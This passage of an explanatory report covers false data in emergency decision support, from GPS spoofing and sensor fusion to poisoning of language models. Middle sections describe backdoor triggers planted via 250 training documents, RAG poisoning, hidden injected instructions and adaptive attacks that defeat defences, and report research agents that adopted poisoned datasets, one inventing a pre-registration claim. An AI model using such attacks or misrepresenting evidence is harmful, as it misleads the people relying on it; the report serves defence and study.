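Combining several sensors should limit drift, because the sensors that are not under attack keep correcting the position estimate. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drift with Devil* on the positioning software of Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The software used a Kalman filter to combine satellite positions received once a second, positions from laser scans (lidar) five times a second and motion data 200 times a second. It checked for outliers with a chi-squared test.

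The team first searched for the most damaging attack by trying false offsets of up to 10 metres on each stretch of ten satellite readings and keeping the ones that pushed the position estimate furthest. With simulated, noise-free sensors, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 cm, because five lidar readings corrected each false satellite reading before the next one arrived. In a four-minute recording of a real drive, the error in 76 per cent of the stretches stayed below 90 cm, the deviation that would take a car off a local road. But in 14 per cent, the estimate was off by more than two metres, and the error grew exponentially.

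In those stretches, both the filter's estimate and the lidar positions tended to be unusually uncertain, so the estimate followed the false satellite positions. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the outlier test began to reject the roughly correct lidar readings. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It resembles the case of two raised gauges, where the test removed the accurate gauge.

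An attacker can't observe the filter's uncertainty from outside but can watch the car. In the team's simulated attack, the false offset stayed small until the car started to stray towards the lane line, then grew. The team tried the attack from many starting points in six recordings. Attacks of up to two minutes took the car off the road from at least 97 per cent of these points and into the opposite lane from about 91 per cent, on average within about half a minute. On the one recording where the team tried random offsets, they took the car off the road in only 3.7 per cent of attempts and into the opposite lane in 0.2 per cent.

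Those success rates are for the best of 180 settings, which the team found by trying them all on each recording. With settings chosen beforehand, the success rates averaged 84 and 81 per cent. The team also assumed an attacker who follows the car, tracks its exact position and fully controls its satellite receiver's output. However, the team made the attack harder by assuming perfect lidar positions for five of the six recordings, which lacked the map that the lidar software needs. The experiments are now dated and don't show how current software would behave. But the weakness comes from combining a Kalman filter with an outlier test, as many systems do, and not from a programming error that Baidu could simply correct.

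### One false position in many systems

Sensor fusion only helps if the sensors are independent, and an airliner has fewer independent sensors than instruments. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that GPS feeds so many systems that a spoofed signal can affect the clocks, the weather radar and the moving map at the same time. A pilot who compares two of these may be comparing readings that depend on the same false signal.

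The false position can also make the ground proximity warning system sound "Pull up!" at a safe altitude. Some pilots switch the alarm off, and Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting it. In its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the airline association IATA also lists the opposite failure, in which the system gives no warning when the ground is close.

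The error also spreads to everyone who receives the false position over AIS or ADS-B. Vehicles can similarly share the objects they detect, so that others can "see" around corners. The residual test cannot detect a false report when only one vehicle can see a place, because one measurement of one unknown always leaves a residual of zero. Sharing is most valuable in those places, so when one vehicle reports a pedestrian behind a wall, the others have to trust or ignore the report until another vehicle can check it.

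### How much interference there is

Jamming and spoofing should be counted separately. Crews notice a missing signal more easily than a false one, as IATA points out, so their reports probably miss more spoofing than jamming.

Reported spoofing incidents rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA (2026). The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The EASA figure comes from *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000.

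As a rough check, workshop slides from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), show that pilots reported between 2.6 and 8.1 per cent of the interference events that monitoring detected between December 2025 and May 2026. Monitoring therefore detected 12 to 38 times as many events as pilots reported. The slides cover interference in general, and crews find spoofing harder to notice, so a factor of 50 for spoofing is plausible but unproven.

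Reported jamming rose less, by 67 per cent over the same two years. The rate at which aircraft lose the GPS signal is a better measure of jamming's effects, and IATA calculates it from data that aircraft record automatically. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025, at a provisional 57.1. Some losses have innocent causes, such as solar storms, and the series doesn't measure spoofing, for which IATA is still developing an indicator.

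Other figures combine the two. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights from January to April 2025, and more than 27 per cent of the region's flights in April, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. That is about 1,000 flights a day in one region. Hunt reports that a year later the researcher Benoit Figuet put the number of affected flights at around 900 a day. The two counts probably define an affected flight differently; otherwise, interference fell sharply.

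Most counts of affected ships come from companies that sell tracking data. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites two such counts from the start of the Iran war. Windward found disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 ships on 28 February alone, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 ships up to 3 March. Neither figure separates jamming from spoofing. *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that Windward's number had risen to more than 1,650 by 7 March.

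Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm, in the Baltic, had already recorded 30 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) presents a Georgia Tech study of spoofing that covers far more ships than the other counts.

### Tankers near the Strait of Hormuz

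Within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, navigation systems wrongly showed ships in the Gulf at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Armed forces use this kind of interference with navigation to divert drones and missiles, and the merchant ships were not the intended targets. According to Windward, whose analyst spoke to CNN for Hunt's article, the interference forced some tankers to reverse course or "go dark", meaning that nobody could receive their AIS signals.

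A captain there was approaching a crowded lane that carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas exports, without reliable positions for the tanker or the ships around it. Turning back made sense even without knowing which positions were false. But a crew that responds to bad data by switching off its AIS removes the ship from everyone else's screen, which makes the shared picture worse. It is hard to say how many tankers turned back because of the interference alone, since attacks on ships and the loss of insurance soon gave captains other reasons, and traffic almost stopped.

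Probable jamming later that year had milder consequences. On the evening of 9 November, about 80 aircraft over the southern North Sea and nearby countries lost GPS for some 20 minutes, according to Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026). Seven of them were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The disruption affected satellite-based approaches, but all seven landed safely with help from air traffic controllers, as UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports. Crews who lose GPS on approach can switch to a landing system that uses ground transmitters.

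The crews' GPS signal was missing rather than false, and they had trained to use an alternative. Nobody has established who was responsible. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports no proof of a connection. According to Hexbird, a well-known map of daily GPS interference stayed green that day, so a clear map doesn't rule out a short attack.

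### Checking a position by other physical means

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation and calculates a position from a known starting point. It receives no radio signals, so nobody can spoof it from a distance, and ICAO singles it out as a source of robustness in aviation. But its errors accumulate. An airliner's unit may be one or two kilometres off after an hour, and a cheap unit in a small drone can be that far off within minutes. Comparing its position with GPS exposes a sudden 20-kilometre jump but not a false signal that stays within the inertial unit's own error. The comparison also fails if the software keeps correcting the inertial unit with satellite positions, because a false position that drifts slowly then pulls the inertial position along with it.

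Other radio signals can provide a position. In January 2026, GPS spoofing caused Starlink internet terminals in Iran to lose 30 to 80 per cent of their packets. Users restored their connections by switching to Starlink's internal position estimates, Inside GNSS reports.

Signal arrival times can show where a transmitter is, whatever position it broadcasts. If a ship claims to be 30 kilometres from one coastal station and 36 from another, its signal, which travels 300 metres per microsecond, must reach the second station 20 microseconds after the first. A different delay means the transmitter is somewhere else. The operator can narrow its position to a curve with two stations, and usually to a single point with a third.

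This check requires enough stations within radio range, so stations on land can't do it across most of the open ocean. It also requires clocks that agree to a fraction of a microsecond. If the stations set their clocks by GPS, the same attack that falsifies the ships' positions can also disable the check. A mismatch doesn't show whether the crew is lying or is being spoofed, because in both cases the ship sends a false position from its true location.

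Comparing positions from several receivers can also reveal spoofing of a ship's own navigation, even without Galileo's signed signals. Receivers at the bow and stern of a 300-metre ship should compute positions about 300 metres apart, but signals from a single spoofing transmitter normally lead both to the same position. On a small drone, receivers are so close together that ordinary positioning errors hide the difference.

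Radar measures the distance and direction of an echo, so a captain can compare it with the position that a nearby ship broadcasts. If there is no echo at that position, the broadcast may be false. An echo with no matching broadcast suggests a ship that has stopped broadcasting. The comparison doesn't work beyond the radar horizon, and in a crowded anchorage several echoes may fit the same broadcast. Interference can also affect radar. The Swedish Maritime Administration has warned of disturbances in radar, AIS and satellite navigation, according to Dagens PS.

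Radar also measures only relative positions. If false signals shift two ships by two kilometres in the same direction, the distance and direction between them still match the radar measurements, just as a false vector Hc still fits the grid model. Comparing the radar outline of the coast with the chart reveals the shift, but only when a coast is within range.

The Swedish agency advises ships to have at least two independent ways of fixing their position, such as radar and visual landmarks, and to carry paper charts. Sailing without GPS can take more work and be less precise. Jens Nielsen, who owns and captains a cargo ship, described a whole day in July without a proper GPS signal between Gdańsk and Gotland. His autopilot stopped working, so someone had to steer by hand with a magnetic compass. He could no longer tell his position to within a few metres, and some Baltic channels are marked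 only electronically.

Software can check a reported position against the laws of motion without a second sensor. A tanker that was at sea five minutes ago can't be at an airport 50 kilometres away, because it would have had to travel at 600 kilometres an hour. Software can reject such jumps immediately, but it misses slow drift, which moves the reported position at a believable speed. A limit based on past data may also reject a true reading in an extraordinary event, such as a sudden rise in the water level below a bursting dam.

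The invented control room can apply the same kind of check to the reported breach. Suppose the water has risen 15 cm in the past hour at the gauge upstream of the mill but has stayed level at the mill gauge. A residual test would probably reject the mill gauge as faulty. That gauge may be stuck, or someone may be replaying an old reading. But a breach near the mill would also hold the level down by letting water escape, so the software might be discarding the first physical sign of the breach. If much water is escaping, the rise at the next gauge downstream should also slow. All three gauges send their readings through the same gateway, so the duty officer also needs an observation from outside it, such as the level on the painted marks at the next bridge.

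## False text and images in systems built on language models

Physical limits make some river gauge readings implausible, but text can describe almost any event, and "The embankment has broken near the old mill" reads the same whether or not it is true. False text can reach a language model by three routes, which differ mainly in speed. Training poisoning takes months, because a developer has to collect the false material and train a model on it before it has any effect. Retrieval poisoning works as soon as a search index includes the planted page, which may take days or, for a news site, minutes. A false item in a live feed works fastest, and in the invented control room it can reach a summary within two minutes.

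### 250 documents and a trigger

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. That would make the largest models the safest, since even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, and reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

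The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each combined a snippet of ordinary text with a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents to work on them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens.

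The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model describe a sound embankment as weak, which is a subtler effect than gibberish. Clean text presumably almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned documents. A false claim about a real embankment would have to compete with true documents about it. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. And the team added the documents directly to the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters.

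The effect can also fade. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. The rate of weakening varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data, but three cases were too few to explain why.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After poisoned fine-tuning, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Fine-tuning data is easier to protect, though. A town that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old incident reports can have someone read them all.

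A trigger phrase has no effect until it reaches the model, but if a control room uses the model to summarise public posts, one post containing the phrase would be enough. If the model then produced gibberish, the officer reading the summary would notice at once and go back to the raw reports, so the damage would be a delay. A backdoor that made the model leave out one street would be much harder to notice, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything so specific.

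### How a planted page gets into an answer

Many systems don't rely on training alone and have the model look things up before it answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts a document collection into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into a vector q and compares it with each passage's vector d, commonly by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

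s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The system picks the k highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, and adds them to the model's prompt with the question. The model writes its answer from this prompt.

A planted document therefore has to get into the collection, score high enough to be among the k passages, and then outweigh the others in the prompt. A large collection offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control room's collection has two million passages and an opponent adds five about the embankment at the old mill. Those five make up 0.00025 per cent of the collection, but if they rank as the top five when the officer asks about the mill, they are all the model reads about it.

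In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which made this risk widely known, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to collections of millions of texts and obtained their chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on the standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them, probably because more genuine passages competed with the false ones to be retrieved. None of the defences gave robust protection.

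A retrieved page can also contain hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background, and the model may follow them. Many developers have published defences against this, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that testing a defence with fixed attacks proves little. They adapted their attacks to 12 defences against injected instructions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Filters for hidden instructions also don't help against a plain false statement, because it contains no instruction.

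### Copies against official sources

When the passages in a prompt contradict each other, the number of copies can matter more than who wrote them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and a multiple-choice question asked for that detail. The team recorded the probability that a model gave to table A's answer, first without sources (C) and then with a source named for each table (C′). The difference,

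SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C),

shows how far the source labels moved the answer. All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

The team then showed each model one table from a government agency and two identical copies of a table from a single social media user. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, and the average result shifted by 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no independent confirmation. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when the team merged the copies into one table with both usernames at the top, so the text appeared only once, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government agency's version.

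These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. They had to answer without first reasoning about the sources, so newer systems may do better. If they don't, a single post that four other people copied could outweigh the fire brigade's report in the control room's 02:06 summary.

### Poisoned datasets and research agents

Newer and more capable systems do have trouble with false data they find themselves. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested three AI agents that can search for data and analyse it on their own: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The team altered copies of real datasets on five topics, such as the safety of self-driving cars, to support false conclusions. They added a misleading description to each copy and uploaded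 it to one of four data-sharing platforms. Another member of the team independently wrote research requests that mentioned no dataset.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 per cent of 450 runs. In 50 per cent of runs, they included the false finding in their work without a caveat (62 per cent for Gemini, 55 for Claude and 31 for Codex). They flagged a problem in only 6 per cent of runs, and mostly attributed it to poor methods rather than manipulation.

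Asking the agents for a more critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion from 61 to 27 per cent. The agents hardly got better at spotting the manipulation, but they were less likely to download the false dataset and more likely to drop it as unsuitable for the more demanding question. In some runs they made the false data look better than its own description did. One agent claimed that the study behind it had been pre-registered, meaning the researchers had published their plan in advance. Others criticised the genuine dataset, repeating objections that the attacker had written into the description of the false one.

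The 84 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an agent would come across a planted dataset on the open web. To avoid spreading false data, the team kept the datasets private, gave the agents a search tool that covered them, and told the agents to try it first. The five topics are also socially contested, and an agent may be harder to mislead on topics where the facts are settled.

Work of this kind is too slow for a decision due in half an hour, but work done long beforehand can still affect that decision. If the town used an agent in the dry season to compile past flood levels, a false dataset could be part of the forecast when the river rises in November.

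### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most discussed suspected case of poisoning outside the laboratory is a network of websites called Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the non-profit American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

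The following month, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the audit used 15 false narratives, and seven of the chatbots cited the network's sites. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a figure of 24 per cent for May, which includes cases where a chatbot failed to respond.

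Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. In November, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts and called the test anecdotal.

| Test | Date | Chatbots | Prompts | Result |
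|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published 6 March 2025 | 10 | Based on 15 false narratives | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 22 April 2025 | 4 | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on very specific claims | 5% of answers supported a false claim, 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard | May 2025 | 10 | Claims from the network | 24% repeated a false claim or failed to respond |
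| UTS | November 2025 | 2 | 2 from NewsGuard | Both chatbots called the claims false |

The rates don't show a trend over time, because the tests used different prompts and counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. If they are right, the 33 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbots misled anyone. The November retest is weak evidence that chatbots have improved, because one of its two prompts had produced no links to the Pravda network in April either, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. That prompt asked whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social.

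The chatbots in the April test differed widely, despite the low averages. Microsoft's Copilot gave 104 of the 416 answers and nearly all of the 34 that cited the network, so it cited the network in roughly three out of ten answers. Google's Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers. For somebody choosing a model for a control room, the figure for that model is more useful than the average.

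Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones, and none in answers about widely debunked claims. The team argues that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites would have turned up for all kinds of prompts. But an opponent who publishes mainly on subjects that nobody else covers would produce the same pattern. Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting such voids, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues concede that some data voids may be artificial. The two sides therefore disagree more about intent than about how the false claims get into the answers.

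The links in the answers are evidence of retrieval, but they don't show that the network has changed what models learn in training. Its reported output of 3.6 million articles in 2024 doesn't show this either, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many ended up in training data.

A new emergency is always a data void at first. In the first half hour after a breach, no newspaper or agency has published anything about it, so a search for the old mill will find whatever somebody has just posted. An answer can also do harm without endorsing a false claim. Only four of the 34 answers used the network's pages to support a false claim, but about a third of the others included them among "conflicting reports". If the officer read in a summary at 02:06 that reports about the embankment conflict, the resulting delay might be all the opponent needed.

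### Pictures from the first hours

Genuine pictures are also scarce in the first hours, so a fake has little to compete with. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. Network Rail, Britain's railway infrastructure operator, learned of it at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). Engineers found the bridge intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

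Network Rail confirmed the stoppage, but the origin of the picture is less clear. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's note of 17 December, calls the picture unverified and says that AI generation was only suspected and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. However, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an AI-incident database entry with a machine-written summary, presents AI generation as a fact.

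None of these accounts mentions a decision support system. Staff learned of a picture and stopped the trains, which was probably right, since a 90-minute delay is much less harmful than a train on a broken bridge. The real earthquake made the damage plausible, and software that combined the picture with earthquake data would have found them consistent.

Real events make fakes plausible elsewhere too. In the Indian state of Bihar, fake pictures showed flooded stations and halted trains on a line that was running normally, according to Jagran's *AI से स्टेशन पर भर दिया पानी!*. At the time, water had reportedly reached the girders of railway bridges, and a stretch of track near New Farakka had subsided the week before.

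After two trains collided near Adamuz in southern Spain in January 2026, police kept reporters away from the wreck. The radio network Cadena SER put an AI-generated picture of it on its website, then removed it within minutes and apologised. The picture still carried the watermark of Google's Gemini and showed misshapen fire engines, as La Voz de Galicia's *Las redes se llenan de falsas imágenes creadas con inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. British newspapers also published pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan that were probably AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets were likely made*. Software that ranks newspapers above social media will give a fake more weight once a newspaper has printed it, even if the newspaper took it from social media.

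In the 2026 Iran war, reported US pressure on satellite companies to withhold images added to the shortage of genuine pictures that analysts could compare with the fake images of painted aircraft.

### What the defences achieve and cost

Removing duplicates takes few resources, and in an experiment by Schuster and colleagues, merging the two copies removed most of their effect. The merged entry should still list everyone who sent the text, since five people may really have seen the same thing. Reworded copies can go undetected, as they can when public reports are grouped. A filter for exact duplicates did nothing against *PoisonedRAG* because its five texts for each question were all worded differently.

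Showing the model each source's standing helps as long as nobody repeats the less credible version. When Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and ignore repetition, copies had less effect, but usually the change was not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained one small model to give the same answers with and without copies and also told it to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by 79 per cent when a government source competed with an unattributed claim, but the model also lost more than a quarter of its original preference for the government source.

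The label has to come from the software that collected the item, because anyone can write "official notice" at the top of a web page. Content credentials or a signature can provide it where they exist. Ranking by type of source also has a drawback, because the first person to see a breach is probably a resident, and residents rank last. The experiment couldn't measure this drawback because both versions of each claim were equally plausible.

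Another defence is to have the model answer from each document separately and let software combine the answers. Xiang and colleagues proposed this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). In a simple version, each of the k documents casts one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, an opponent who replaces m of the documents can take m votes from the first and give them to the second. The result is safe as long as

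n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

Suppose seven of ten retrieved documents say the embankment is intact, one says it has broken and two say nothing about it. The lead is six votes, so replacing two documents with planted ones can't change the result, but replacing three could produce a tie. If all the documents are put in one prompt, there is no such guarantee, and a single well-written text might decide the answer.

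Voting takes ten model calls instead of one, and it loses any answer that requires two documents together. If one document gives the river level at the mill and another gives the height of the embankment there, neither can show on its own that the water will come over. Voting also can't fill a data void, so if the only documents about the breach are planted, they determine the answer.

A model can also decline to answer, but many models rarely do. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models the option "Can't be answered" for conflicts that the tables could not resolve. Without source labels, eight models assigned this option a probability below 10 per cent, and only one assigned it more than half. Software that abstains whenever the lead in the vote is too small is safer, but an opponent can exploit this by planting just enough contradictions to keep the system silent until the deadline has passed.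 The display should therefore show the competing claims and their sources instead of going blank.

The strongest measured result comes from an audit that Gyevnár and colleagues had their agents run before using a dataset. The agents looked for papers citing the dataset, checked its downloads and ratings, searched for odd statistics, compared it with related data and considered whether someone might have manipulated it. In 150 runs with the audit, no false conclusion got through without a caveat. When the agents were only told to act as rigorous scientists, 17 per cent got through without one.

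Zero in 150 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent. The agents also kept using the poisoned dataset in some way in 40 per cent of the audited runs, and in three cases they advised against a genuine dataset. More importantly, the attacker didn't adapt. Some of the warning signs were impossible values or suspiciously even distributions, which a careful forger would avoid. The best predictor of a high-risk rating was inconsistency with related datasets, which is harder to avoid without planting the related datasets as well.

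AI tools used to check pictures can identify fakes as genuine. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, replies from the chatbot Grok stated that an AI-generated picture of an injured man appeared to be genuine. An AI overview in Google Lens, a picture search tool, described the same picture as a still from a BBC report, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025), so checking one tool against the other would not have exposed the fake. Even a perfect detector would only establish how a picture was made, not whether it shows the event in question. During a flood, it would accept a genuine photograph of a flood in another town, and it might reject a real photograph that the sender's phone had sharpened with AI.

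Comparing a picture with known facts often works better. In the Adamuz case, one fake showed two trains run by Iryo, although one of the trains in the collision was an Alvia, and the landscape didn't match the area. Suppose the control room receives a sharp, evenly lit photograph of the broken embankment at 02:12, and the sender claims to have taken it two minutes earlier. The mill camera shows almost nothing but darkness and rain, so the call-taker should ask the sender what lit the scene.

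## Combining sources so that a few false ones cannot decide the result

The officer still has to combine whatever the call-taker learns about one photograph with everything else on her screen. The weight a repeated claim deserves depends mainly on whether its sources are independent.

### Four reports or one

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a broken embankment is 1 per cent before anyone reports one, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of a breach is five times as likely if the embankment has broken as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then multiplies the odds by five. Four reports multiply them by 5⁴ = 625, which gives odds of 625 to 99, or a probability of 86 per cent.

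Now suppose that the other three senders copied the first. They would have posted the same text whether or not the embankment had broken, so their posts leave the odds at 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8 per cent. One more witness who had seen the breach independently would raise the probability to 20 per cent.

Often nobody is sure who copied whom. If each of the three later reports has a 20 per cent chance of being independent, a rough method is to count each as a fifth of a report. Together with the first report, that makes 1.6 reports, which multiply the odds by 5^1.6, or about 13, and give a probability of 12 per cent.

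### How to recognise copies

Agreement on a true fact is weak evidence of copying, because accurate sources agree anyway. Agreement on the same mistake is much stronger evidence, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turned this into a calculation. If two independent sources are right with probabilities A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely wrong answers, the probability that both give the same wrong answer is

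(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n.

If the second source copies a share c of its answers from the first, the probability is

c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n.

Suppose two residents are each right 80 per cent of the time about details such as street names, with ten possible wrong answers and c = 0.8. The first formula gives 0.004 and the second 0.161, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while one shared correct detail multiplies them by only 1.2. If two posts both put the old mill on the wrong bank of the river, they probably have a common origin. An example in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives a similar factor, about 49, for two sources that name the same wrong city as a state capital.

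Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, many of which apparently copied one another's author lists. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting found the correct authors for 71 per cent. Allowing for the shops' different accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, and allowing for copying instead raised it to 83 per cent. The full method, which also recognised near-identical spellings, reached 89 per cent, but it took over three minutes, compared with a fifth of a second for voting. Computers are faster now, but an emergency service would still do better to look for sources that habitually copy before an emergency begins.

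Timing can also help reveal copying. If one source repeatedly changes its entry within seconds after another does, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, neighbours who hear the same siren also post within seconds of each other, and an opponent can add random delays between false posts. Shared suppliers are easier to look up if the input inventory lists them, and they can reveal dependence before any error has occurred.

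The method based on shared mistakes fails when copiers are in the majority, because the software then treats their answer as correct and finds no shared mistakes. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, demonstrated this by taking 13 AI agents built on five language models and adding simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answers to school science questions. When the software looked for shared mistakes, its accuracy fell to about 46 per cent. When it grouped agents by base model and gave each group about one vote, accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent however many false agents she added. If the false agents hid their base model, grouping agents by how often they agreed still gave about 72 per cent.

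### Estimates with an unknown correlation

Treating correlated measurements as independent is like counting a witness twice, and it makes the error band too narrow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that data streams can become correlated because they use the same map or because one already contains measurements from the other. It recommends that systems exchange residuals instead of finished estimates where possible, because residuals are closer to independent.

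If the correlation remains unknown, covariance intersection provides a cautious way to combine two estimates. Let x₁ and x₂ be the estimates and P₁ and P₂ their error variances. The software chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

x = P(ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂).

The formula for independent estimates adds the two precisions, 1/P₁ and 1/P₂, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which both estimates have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent reduces the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

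When both estimates are of a single number, covariance intersection can never do better than the more precise of the two. It is useful when the estimates are precise about different things. Suppose two drones locate a drifting boat using the same, possibly faulty map. One has a typical error of 10 metres east–west and 100 metres north–south, and the other has the reverse. With ω = ½, covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 14 metres in each direction. Assuming that the drones' errors are independent would give 10 metres, which might be too optimistic because they share a map.

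Covariance intersection protects against double counting. According to *State Estimation* (2026), its stated uncertainty is safe for any ω between 0 and 1, but often larger than necessary because the method can't exploit whatever independence exists. The method also requires that neither input understate its own error, a condition given in *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023). An opponent who reports a false position with a tiny variance breaks that condition, and a program that picks ω to make P small will give the false position nearly all the weight.

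### The median, the trimmed mean and dropping sources

Like the median, a trimmed mean is a robust way to combine readings. It removes the k highest and k lowest readings and averages the rest.

Suppose seven gauges at the same place read 297, 298, 299, 300, 301, 302 and 303 cm, and an opponent changes some of the readings to 360, starting with the highest.

| False readings | Mean | Mean after trimming two at each end | Median |
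|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 308 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 316 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 325 | 320 | 300 |
| 4 | 333 | 340 | 360 |

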